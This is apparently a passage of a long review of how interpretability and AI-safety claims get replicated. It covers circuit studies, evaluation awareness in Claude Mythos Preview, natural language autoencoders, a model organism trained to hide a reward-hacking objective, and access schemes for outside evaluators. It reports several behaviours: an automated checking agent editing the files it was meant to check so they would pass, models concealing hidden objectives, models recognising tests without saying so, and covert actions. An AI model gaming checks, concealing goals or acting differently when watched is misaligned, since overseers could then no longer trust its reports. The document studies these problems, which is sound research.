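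The lower rate of 0.27 for circuits of equal size is hard to interpret because the average includes the largest circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which all led to the same statement. For circuits of 10 to 2,000 connections, the rate was between 0.34 and 0.58. The figures for these smaller circuits are more relevant because researchers look for circuits to get a compact explanation.

The study covers one model and one task. More than half of the combinations yielded no circuit that met the required standard, and one of the four performance measures accounted for 52% of the combinations that did. Mahale has registered a repeat of the study on Pythia 160M, and the registration states what would count as a failure to replicate, but the repeat had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

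### When the wording goes further than the experiment

A replication can confirm a measurement without supporting the sentence that the original researchers built on it. Makou and colleagues again found that the name movers have the strongest effects, for instance, but this doesn't make them "the" mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, tried to measure how common such gaps are. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each on a three-step ladder:

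1. **Association:** a property can be read from the activations.
2. **Intervention:** changing the activations changes the output, on average, for the prompts tested.
3. **Counterfactual:** for a particular prompt, the output would have been different if the activation had been different.

The audit compared the step that a paper's method can support with the step that its wording suggests. If researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" a concept, the method is on the first step, but the audit's rules put the wording on the third. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%) had wording stronger than the method could support, 23 of them by two steps.

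Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, made the main ratings under human supervision. Seven language models, including Opus, then repeated the classification. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for methods but only 0.56 for wording. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement. All seven models agreed on the wording rating for only 34% of the claims. When Opus repeated the task with a fixed prompt, it found a gap in 41.9% of claims, more than 11 percentage points below its first result.

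The result depends a lot on how one reads a few common words. If "the circuit" means only the circuit that the researchers found, and doesn't imply that no other exists, some of the gaps disappear. Recoding 12 such cases reduces the share to 47%. The paper's own checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, although the audit put "encodes" on the top step. The raters also ignored hedges such as "may", so a cautious sentence could count as a strong claim.

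Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One paper they used to calibrate the ratings had claimed to fully reverse-engineer an algorithm, which was a stronger claim than its method supported, yet several groups had replicated its findings. The audit does show that anyone planning a replication should first decide which interpretation of a claim to test, because testing whether a circuit affects the output requires a different experiment from testing whether it is the only one that can.

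### Three explanations of one small network

Lan and colleagues argue for auditing by citing a dispute about networks so small that access was never a problem. The task was to combine permutations. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row gives the same result as some single rearrangement. The network receives the two and has to name the single one. It has one hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs, so a researcher can try them all.

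Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that such networks use matrices. A matrix can represent each rearrangement, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that before the network combined its two inputs, almost every neuron took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, such as the set of all rearrangements that put card 1 in position 5. In their account, such a neuron fires when a particular card is certainly not in a particular position. Five cards and five positions make 25 such pairs, enough to identify the answer. They tested this account with interventions and did extensive work to find out why it differed from the earlier one.

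Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had overlooked. Imagine five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, one for each card. The matrix for a rearrangement, *ρ(x)*, swaps the arrows in the same way that the rearrangement swaps the cards. A neuron's response to the first input *x* is approximately

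$$w(x) = b^{\top} \rho(x)\, a,$$

where *b* is one of the arrows and *a* is a fixed direction. The formula contains a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had thought. But all the matrix can do to *b* is turn it into one of the five arrows, so the neuron has at most five possible values. Every rearrangement that turns *b* into the same arrow gives the same value, and these sets are the cosets that Stander and colleagues saw. Both teams had described part of the same calculation.

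To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network. Trying every input would give the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, but a correct explanation should allow a shorter calculation. Their program ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They could not derive any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

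This is a stricter test than most claims in the field have faced, because a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. However, it left 55% of the networks without a guarantee of 95%. Those networks may work somewhat differently, or the calculation may have been too crude for them. Wu and colleagues describe their account as a step towards unifying the earlier ones. Nobody knows how to produce a comparable proof for a whole language model, which has far too many possible inputs to try them all.

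The disagreement arose despite unrestricted access, but that access allowed a third team to study the same kind of network and resolve much of it.

### How well automated checkers do

AI agents can already carry out some of these checks. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, which runs a study's code and uses a checklist to assess whether the evidence supports the conclusions, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings extend to new data or another model. They tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. People wrote ten, and AI agents produced the other 20, half as replications of known results and half in answer to open questions.

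The system agreed with human judges on more than 80% of the checks in each area. It caught 67 (77%) of the 87 failures that the judges found and reported another 51 that they had missed. When the researchers let it read the code but not run it, or gave it only the written report, its agreement with the judges fell to about 45% on average.

Some of the problems were simple. One published repository lacked the code for two of its paper's experiments, and another contained a notebook file that would not open. Finding others required comparing numbers with conclusions. An agent repeating the Mary and John study wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name.

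People still noticed problems that the system missed. In one study of multilingual prompts, an agent reported an effect of +0.13 as if it applied to the whole task, when it came from a single translation exercise.

The human judges were three of the paper's authors, with just one judge for each piece of research. This makes the human benchmark uncertain, and the 51 additional problems depend on the judgement of people who built the system. The scoring also favoured finding faults, because the researchers ran the system three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one. This catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms.

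The system was weakest at checking whether a finding extends to other models. It sometimes gave a pass after checking only something general, such as whether the early layers of a second model had a similar role, and the judges considered this insufficient. In early trials, it occasionally edited the files it was meant to check so that they would pass. Newer agents would probably do better than this one, which dates from February 2026. For now, the results support using such systems to find missing files, broken code and mismatched numbers, while a person decides what counts as the same mechanism in a different model.

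### Which studies get checked

None of these replications needed a service like NDIF. The largest model was LLaMA-2-13B, which takes up 26 GB at 16-bit precision and fits on one GPU. The results therefore don't show how often findings hold in models with 70 or 405 billion parameters, or how often anyone has tested this.

Researchers chose these studies for practical reasons. Makou and colleagues wanted familiar results to demonstrate their software. Mahale used GPT-2 small because earlier work on the same questions had used models of that size. Dotsinski and colleagues started from a study with public code, even if it needed repair. These choices are sensible for each team, but together they favour small models, famous claims and studies with available materials.

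The focus on small models and claims with working code probably makes the field look more reliable than it is, because researchers who publish working code may also have been more careful in other ways, and claims about small models have had more opportunities to be corrected. Publication may have the opposite effect. Lan and colleagues point out that checking existing work brings little prestige, and a team that finds an error has more to write about than one that confirms everything. Dotsinski and colleagues devoted much of their paper to new tests, which produced most of the surprising results.

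An invented example shows how the two effects can combine. Suppose the field has made 100 claims. Sixty concern small models and have working code, and 80% of these are sound. The other 40 concern large models or lack code, and 50% of these are sound, so 68% of all the claims are sound. If researchers check all 60 of the easy claims but only four of the difficult ones, they should confirm about 50 out of 64, or 78%. If they then publish every failure but only half of the confirmations, the literature will contain 25 successes and 14 failures, or 64% successes. A reader who saw only the published results could not tell which of these percentages was closest to the true share of sound claims.

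For a better estimate, a team would have to list the claims first, draw a sample that includes claims about large models, and define success for each claim in advance. It would also have to report the claims it could not test because the code, the autoencoder or the model was unavailable. The team could start with data from Joshi and colleagues, who recorded for each of 186 claims whether they could find evidence of a replication and how it had turned out. Their selection of papers wasn't random either, but comparing those records by model size and availability of code would at least show which kinds of claim nobody has checked.

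## Claims about closed frontier models and what outsiders could test

The replications described so far all used models that anyone can download. Some of the field's most consequential claims concern closed frontier models, such as the claim that a model internally represents a safety test as a test even when its output doesn't mention it. Only the developer can run the experiments behind such a claim. Outsiders can read the developer's account, send prompts if they have access to the model, or try the same experiment on a different model.

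### Why closed models support so few conclusions

Michaelov and colleagues describe three obstacles, one of which is that developers change and withdraw their models. Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI no longer offers either of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that part of the comparison.

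Users reach a closed model through a product that may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If the product gets a sum right, the user can't tell whether the language model or the calculator computed it.

The remaining obstacle is that some tests need information closed models don't provide. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model understands that someone without a pillow could stuff a sweater with leaves but not with water. The direct test compares the probabilities the model assigns to "leaves" and "water", even if it would have chosen a third word. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that gives the probability of whatever word the user picks. Asking the model which word makes more sense is a different test, because the result also depends on how well the model answers questions.

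Their verdict depends on what the researcher wants to conclude:

| Conclusion | From a closed model | From an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Some system can do this task | Yes | Yes |
| This proposed solution works, and others can verify it | Yes | Yes |
| The model performs at this level | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| One model outperforms another | Only if researchers can also separate model from product | Yes |
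| The model's behaviour has this explanation, judging by outputs | Only if the developer also supplies the missing information | Yes |
| The model uses this internal mechanism | No | Sometimes |

The last row is marked "sometimes" because some questions also need checkpoints or training data. Testing whether a mechanism was an accident of one training run requires comparing several training runs of the same model.

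Anthropic's researchers have Claude's weights and can intervene on its activations as freely as anyone can on GPT-2. Outsiders cannot do this, which is a problem because only the people making the claim can check it.

### Signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Developers test new models in staged situations, such as a user of a darknet shop trying to buy weapons-grade uranium. A model that refuses only because it recognises the test might behave differently in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports how often the model showed such recognition in its text and in its activations.

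Anthropic first discarded conversations whose scenario openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. A grading model then checked each of Mythos Preview's turns, including its written reasoning, for remarks about being tested. The researchers also took the model's activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the response begins. A second model, the activation verbalizer, turned this activation into a short English description, and a grader checked the description for signs that Mythos Preview was treating the conversation as an evaluation.

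| Share of turns | Text mentions a test | Text doesn't mention one |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in the activation | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| No signs in the activation | 0.8% | 83.0% |

The other 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) compares 6.5% with 0.8%, but the smaller figure covers only turns where the text mentioned a test and the activations showed no sign of one. In total, the activations showed signs of a test in 6.8% of turns and the text mentioned one in 1.1%, a ratio of about six to one rather than the eight to one implied by the paper's comparison.

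The table also suggests that the detector misses many cases. When the model said it was in a test, the verbalizer had picked this up only about a quarter of the time (0.3 out of 1.1). This may be because the researchers read the activation before the response, and the model became suspicious while writing. In that case, the reading would also miss any suspicion that arises later and never reaches the text.

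The unit of counting matters even more. Measured by conversation instead of by turn, 28.7% contained at least one unspoken sign.

False alarms probably don't account for most of the result. The same method flagged only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) from real use of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic cautions that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A separate probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

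To test whether the recognition affected behaviour, the researchers built three steering directions from matched prompts, such as prompts in which an agent does or doesn't realise it is being tested. Subtracting these directions made the model somewhat more willing to help users with harmful requests. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and even the steered model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering. The researchers also used random directions as a control, to check whether any disturbance makes a model behave worse. But they ran these experiments on an earlier version of Mythos Preview with slightly different scenarios, so the results don't show what effect the signs behind the 6.5% figure had in the final model.

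In related work with OpenAI, Apollo Research reports that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers deleted remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning. This makes it more plausible that evaluation awareness affects behaviour in closed models generally, but it is not a check on the figures for Mythos Preview.

Most outsiders can't repeat any part of the Mythos Preview study because Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity, and to some external testers. Someone with the scenarios and the model's full text could check the 1.1% figure. Checking the 6.8% figure requires the activations and the verbalizer, and repeating the steering experiment requires changing activations during a run.

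Outsiders could check one part of the claim without access to the model. If Anthropic published the verbalizer's descriptions and the grading instructions, others could regrade the descriptions and see how many of the ambiguous 9.4% they would count. The system card contains excerpts from four conversations, which illustrate the finding but are far too few for a recount.

### Turning activations into text

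Anthropic explained the verbalizer in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, claim that their method can reveal things a model represents but doesn't say. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

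$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

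Researchers tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) detect evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 by changing conditions that ought to affect it. The measured awareness was higher in evaluations than in real use, rose and fell with steering, and stayed level or fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate for ordinary conversations on claude.ai was below 1%.

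These percentages depend heavily on a counting rule. The researchers read 50 randomly chosen tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any one description mentioned an evaluation. If each description does so with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of counting a transcript is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}.$$

A rate of 16% then corresponds to a *p* of only 0.35%, or about one description in 290. Reading 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the rate to about 50%. The rise would be smaller if real mentions cluster in certain transcripts, as they probably do, but the figure still depends partly on how much the researchers read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure was even lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being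 tested.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the three manipulations show that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that it is a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. Better access alone wouldn't settle this. Researchers would have to design prompts that sound artificial but clearly come from real users, and then measure whether the descriptions indicate a test or real use.

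Even a part of the study that needs only the model's text output can be hard to repeat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Anyone with an account could try this, but they report that the result appears not to replicate on Anthropic's public interface, because it is sensitive to sampling settings. Without that disclosure, an outsider who failed to reproduce the result could not have known why.

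### What happened when others tried the method

Anthropic released the training code and NLAs for open-weight models. kitft's *NLA Models* page on Hugging Face lists NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, but none for Claude. Outsiders can also train their own, as AlexWortega did for a much smaller model in *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training stage took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,600 at the October rental rate.

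In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested two of the released NLAs using sets of accounts of a conversation. Each set contained one true account and several false ones that changed a detail or two. A language model used the NLA's description to rank the accounts. A score of 0% meant the description helped no more than a description of some other conversation, and 100% meant the model always ranked the true account first.

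| What the judge read | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| The NLA's description | 12% | About 25% |
| The conversation itself | 92–100% | 92–100% |

The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen. In a hypothetical case, they might show that a user was planning a holiday rather than filling in a tax return, but not whether the destination was Lisbon or Porto. This agrees with Anthropic's own advice to read the descriptions for themes instead of single claims.

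Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the conversation doesn't reveal. A simple probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. This is the more worrying result for a safety auditor, who can already read the conversation and needs the tool to find what isn't in it.

The percentages don't carry over to Claude, whose NLAs may be better or worse. But Denamganaï also proves that a high training score can't guarantee true descriptions in any model, including Claude. If a verbalizer always wrote "cat" for "dog" and its reconstructor always swapped the word back, the score would be unchanged, but every human reader would be misled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes of this kind by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly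 worse, which is evidence against such a code in their NLAs.

In Claude, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training recipe on open Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models and found that unsupported details increased, although the descriptions also became more useful for predicting behaviour. The difference could come from the models, the length of training or how each team counted false claims. Nobody outside Anthropic can find out which, because doing so would require running the newer measurement on Claude's NLAs.

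In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that results on all their tests improved early in training, but that some got worse again with extended training. An outsider who trains an NLA for longer or shorter than Anthropic did could therefore get different results even on the same model. Mossing also worked on the original study.

### A model with a hidden objective, rebuilt on Llama

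Sometimes researchers rebuild the model itself. In an Anthropic exercise, four teams investigated a version of Claude that the company had secretly trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training covered 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and taught it to conceal that it was exploiting them. Outsiders couldn't test their own auditing tools on that model.

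Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, therefore rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released the weights and training data. According to the account on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they followed the original three training stages, beginning with made-up documents about the 52 flaws. The new model also pursued the objective in situations it hadn't met in training and hid it from automated questioning.

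Others have since used it. *Diff Mining* (2026), a method that compares a model's logits before and after fine-tuning, found words related to at least a third of the 52 flaws. *AuditBench* (2026) adds more versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

Outsiders could now try to repeat one of the main NLA results. Anthropic reports that an automated auditor with an NLA, without seeing any training data, found the hidden objective of a modified Claude model in 12–15% of attempts, versus less than 3% with other tools. The Llama version of the modified model is public, and so is an NLA for ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. At 16 bits, the model and both halves of the NLA would fit on NDIF's largest machine, at about 378 GB in total.

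However, a failure would be hard to interpret. Anthropic built its NLA from the hidden-objective model itself and read a layer just before the middle. When it read a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions no longer mentioned reward models. The public NLA for Llama reads at about that depth, at layer 53 of 80. A fair attempt would probably have to start by training a new NLA at an earlier layer.

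The substitute may also lack an ability that the method relies on. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked both the original Llama and the rebuilt version 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and training, and found their answers about themselves unreliable. A lie detector trained on such answers could fail on Llama but work on a model that reports on itself more accurately. Success on the substitute can also be misleading. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on implanted behaviours vary with how researchers implanted them, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds these would find behaviours that arise naturally.

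### Introspection, from Claude to open models

Substitution worked better in the studies of introspection. The original experiment, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), tested whether Claude could detect a change to its own activations. The researcher added a direction representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes answered yes and named the concept, and it answered yes before its own text could have revealed the concept.

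*Latent Introspection* (2026) puts the detection rate for Opus 4 and 4.1 at about 20%, and notes that results from proprietary models left open whether the effect could be reproduced elsewhere. The paper reproduces it in Qwen-32B with a stricter design, in which the researchers steered the model only during the first turn of the conversation and stopped before it answered. Two larger models also showed the effect. Because the researchers could read the logits, they could look for weak signs of detection that didn't show up in the model's answers.

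*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and OLMo 3.1 32B. With the original prompt, Gemma and Qwen detected injected concepts at moderate rates and never reported one when none had been injected. Before its chat training, Gemma reported an injected concept in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one.

OLMo's developers have published checkpoints from each stage of training, so the researchers could find out when the model became able to distinguish real injections from false ones. The final weights alone would not have been enough to show this. The model still couldn't make the distinction after it was trained to imitate good answers, but it could after the next stage, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

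They then traced the mechanism in Gemma. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model output "no". Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, so this isn't a fully independent check on the company's discovery, but the models and code are public, so outsiders can rerun the experiments.

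### What a substitute can and can't show

Researchers often turn to substitutes because they have no alternative. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* follows up an Anthropic finding that models which learn to cheat on coding tasks also start to misbehave elsewhere. The researchers had neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training, and couldn't tell whether the finding held more generally, so they tried to reproduce it with open models.

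The introspection studies on Gemma, Qwen and OLMo show that the effect isn't peculiar to Claude and that the injection method can detect it, which makes it less likely that the original result was a mistake. But they provide almost no evidence about whether Claude's rate is really 20%. If the true rate were 10% and a grading error had doubled it, these studies would have had the same results. They provide equally little evidence about the 6.5% rate for Mythos Preview and the 16% rate for Opus 4.6.

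A failure on a substitute model can expose a flaw in a method, but it doesn't refute a claim about Claude, just as the weak result on Llama 3.1 8B didn't refute the finding about GPT-2. Claude may have an ability that the substitute lacks, even though the overall gap in capability is now small.

One reply is that this matters little, because general methods are worth more than single numbers. Mythos Preview's 6.5% applies to one model in one set of staged conversations. By June 2026, Anthropic was already reporting new measurements of the same behaviour for a successor, Claude Mythos 5. A number that goes out of date in two months may not be worth checking independently. The accuracy of NLA descriptions, by contrast, matters for every model audited with them, and outsiders have already learned a good deal about it from Qwen and Gemma. They also found out more about how introspection works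 in Gemma than Anthropic had published about Claude.

This argument is good for scientific questions but weaker when someone makes a decision based on the number. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card, Anthropic considered the rate of about 29% of transcripts low enough, together with other evidence, to conclude that it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how Mythos Preview behaves in unusual cases. That conclusion would be less secure if the verbalizer had missed most of the awareness, and no experiment on Gemma could show that it had. Apollo Research uses the 6.5% to argue that outside evaluators need access to activations. That argument would still hold if the figure were off by a few points, since it requires only that unspoken awareness exists and that reading the text misses it. Anthropic's conclusion depends on how common unspoken awareness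 is, and checking that requires access to Mythos Preview.

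## Access arrangements that would allow independent verification

The public can't read Mythos Preview's activations as Anthropic's researchers can, so outsiders can't check how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Publishing the weights would let them check, but so would several narrower kinds of access.

### What researchers asked for in 2023

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed the research literature and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Some researchers had dropped projects, such as studies of behaviours that only the most capable systems show, because they couldn't get suitable access to those systems. Others could run their experiments but struggled to explain the results because developers hadn't disclosed enough about how they built and trained the models.

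Bucknall and Trager divide access into five kinds: sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and obtaining background material such as training data and checkpoints. Probing requires inspecting internals, and activation patching also requires modifying them. Their list also includes inserting custom functions, which run the researcher's own calculations on values inside the model, as NDIF's users do.

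Bucknall and Trager recommended in 2023 that developers build "research APIs", interfaces that give trusted researchers more access than the commercial product does. The core features would be logits and a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, families of related models, better information about each model, and versions that stay available after newer ones come out. None of these would let a researcher read an activation. Bucknall and Trager knew that interpretability research needs extensive access to internals, but they expected such access to become important for evaluations only if the methods became reliable and standardised. Their interviewees disagreed about how attainable that was. The methods still aren't standardised, but Anthropic now uses them as evidence in its system cards, so outsiders have more reason to want access to internals than they did in 2023.

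### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standard access packages, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and written reasoning, checkpoints, versions without safety training | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
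| AL2 | Token probabilities, fine-tuning, control over sampling, responses of safety filters | Evaluation methods, tool and sampling settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Reading and changing activations, gradients and logits | Full internal evaluation reports, breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

In their general classification, Charnock and colleagues treat observing activations as grey-box access, but they leave it out of the AL2 package. An evaluator would therefore need AL3 to check the claim about Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

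The packages are for testing dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Fine-tuning is very useful for those tests but much less useful for checking a claim about internals, because it changes the model the claim is about. Someone checking the Mythos claim would gain more from permission to read activations at one layer than from everything in AL2. Charnock and colleagues allow for mixtures of access like this.

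Charnock and colleagues also match the levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They match AL1 to the standard the Code describes as best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods. The Code also sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations, while Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

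The Code is open to interpretation on whether outside evaluators are entitled to activations. Appendix 3.4 mentions activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate", and Apollo Research reads this as a standard for in-house evaluators. Charnock and colleagues apply the same appendix to outside evaluators, but treat access to activations as more than current practice requires. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, write that signatories commit to giving independent evaluators access to internal components where appropriate. On any of these readings, the developer is the first to decide what is appropriate.

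### Releasing the weights

If Anthropic published Mythos Preview's weights, anyone with enough hardware could choose the experiments, and any number of teams could repeat them. The claim is that the activations showed signs of a test in 6.8% of turns, while the text mentioned one in 1.1%. A sceptic could write new scenarios, train a new detector and count again. To estimate a rate near 6.8% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the sceptic would need about

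$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.068 \times 0.932}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}400 \text{ turns}.$$

The true number would be higher because turns from the same conversation resemble each other, but the experiment is still small. The sceptic could also steer the model to see whether recognising a test changes its behaviour.

Releasing a model's weights can't be reversed, however, and it gives everyone the model's abilities along with its internals. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners and testers. People who download a model can also train away its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues cite WormGPT, a phishing and malware tool whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on malicious data.

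Weights shared only with approved researchers can still leak. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model this way in February 2023, and the full weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer could instead wait to release weights until other open-weight models are equally capable, which would reduce the added danger. Outsiders could then check old claims about the model, but too late to influence the decision to deploy it.

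### Sending experiments to the developer

NDIF's creators argue that developers of closed models could run the same kind of service. The developer would load a fixed version of the model, and researchers would send it experiments as they do with NDIF. The developer would decide which layers researchers may use and which results they get back.

To check the Mythos claim, the researcher could send pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the situation looks like a test. The server would use them to calculate a direction for recognising tests, then score 2,400 new turns against it. A grading model would label whether the text of each turn mentions a test. With two yes-or-no answers per turn, the results would fit in 600 bytes.

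Returning raw activations would be more useful for exploring the model, but it can give away the weights. Much of a transformer's work consists of multiplying a vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to produce another vector, *y = Wx*. Suppose an attacker records *d* independent inputs, where *d* is the length of *x*, and the corresponding outputs. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the columns of *Y*, the attacker can calculate the weights:

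$$W = Y X^{-1}$$

Llama 405B has a width *d* of 16,384, so about 1,100 sentences of 15 tokens would be enough in principle for one matrix. Rounding errors would raise the number, and the attacker would have to repeat this for every matrix in the model.

Limiting the size of the results makes copying a model's weights much harder. If each experiment could return at most 16 KB, which is enough for one patching score per layer for 32 sentences, copying all 810 GB of Llama 405B's weights would take about 50 million experiments. The developer would notice long before that many had run. The limit doesn't protect small secrets, though. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities alone can reveal details such as the width of a model's layers.

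A researcher chooses experiments within the developer's rules, sends them in a file, and gets back only short results. A second team can send the same file and should get the same results, if it can get an account and the developer still offers that version of the model. The developer would have to keep old models available, which takes up GPUs that could be serving customers. The developer would also see every prompt that researchers send, and if it later trained a model on those prompts, deliberately or by accident, the test would lose much of its value.

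### Working in a secured environment

Some checks can't be planned in advance. A researcher may need to look at raw activations to find out which layer matters, or to discover that a detector meant to recognize tests responds to stiff, artificial wording instead. To allow this kind of exploration, evaluators could work at the developer's offices or on machines that can't export data. They would sign a contract, pass a background check and get temporary accounts. They could examine whatever the contract covers, and someone would review their results before the results left the building.

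Evaluators in such a room could train their own verbalizer, which would be a stronger check on the Mythos claim than reusing Anthropic's. The main training stage took a day and a half for the much smaller Gemma 3 27B. The Code's 20 business days would therefore leave time to find a mistake and train again, but a week probably wouldn't.

A secure enclave, a part of a computer that shields the data and programs inside it from the machine's owner, can also protect both sides. In principle, an evaluator could run an experiment on the developer's model without seeing its weights, and without the developer seeing the prompts. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient before they work reliably for large computations, and that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time.

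Evaluators remember what they learn on site, and Charnock and colleagues note that people who evaluate several companies' models could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. A second team would need its own agreement to repeat the work, and the developer might hesitate to give many teams this much access. The arrangement therefore suits a few deep investigations better than routine replication.

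### Government evaluators inside the company

A government could also station its own evaluators at a developer, as US bank regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks. Existing government evaluators depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both bodies several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters work.

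Evaluators with legal powers could insist on seeing the deployed version of a model and the records of its real use. This matters for the Mythos claim, because false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations than in the coding sessions that Anthropic checked. An academic would need users' private conversations to test that, but a government evaluator could count the false alarms on the company's own machines and take away only the total.

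The agency would choose the experiments, so its priorities would determine which claims get checked. The US center's mandate has focused on national security since 2025, and the center might never investigate what a model represents internally. The agency might also keep its findings secret. Another country's institute could repeat the work if the company or the law gave it access, but the public would have to trust both institutes without being able to check their results.

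### An auditor's report with redactions

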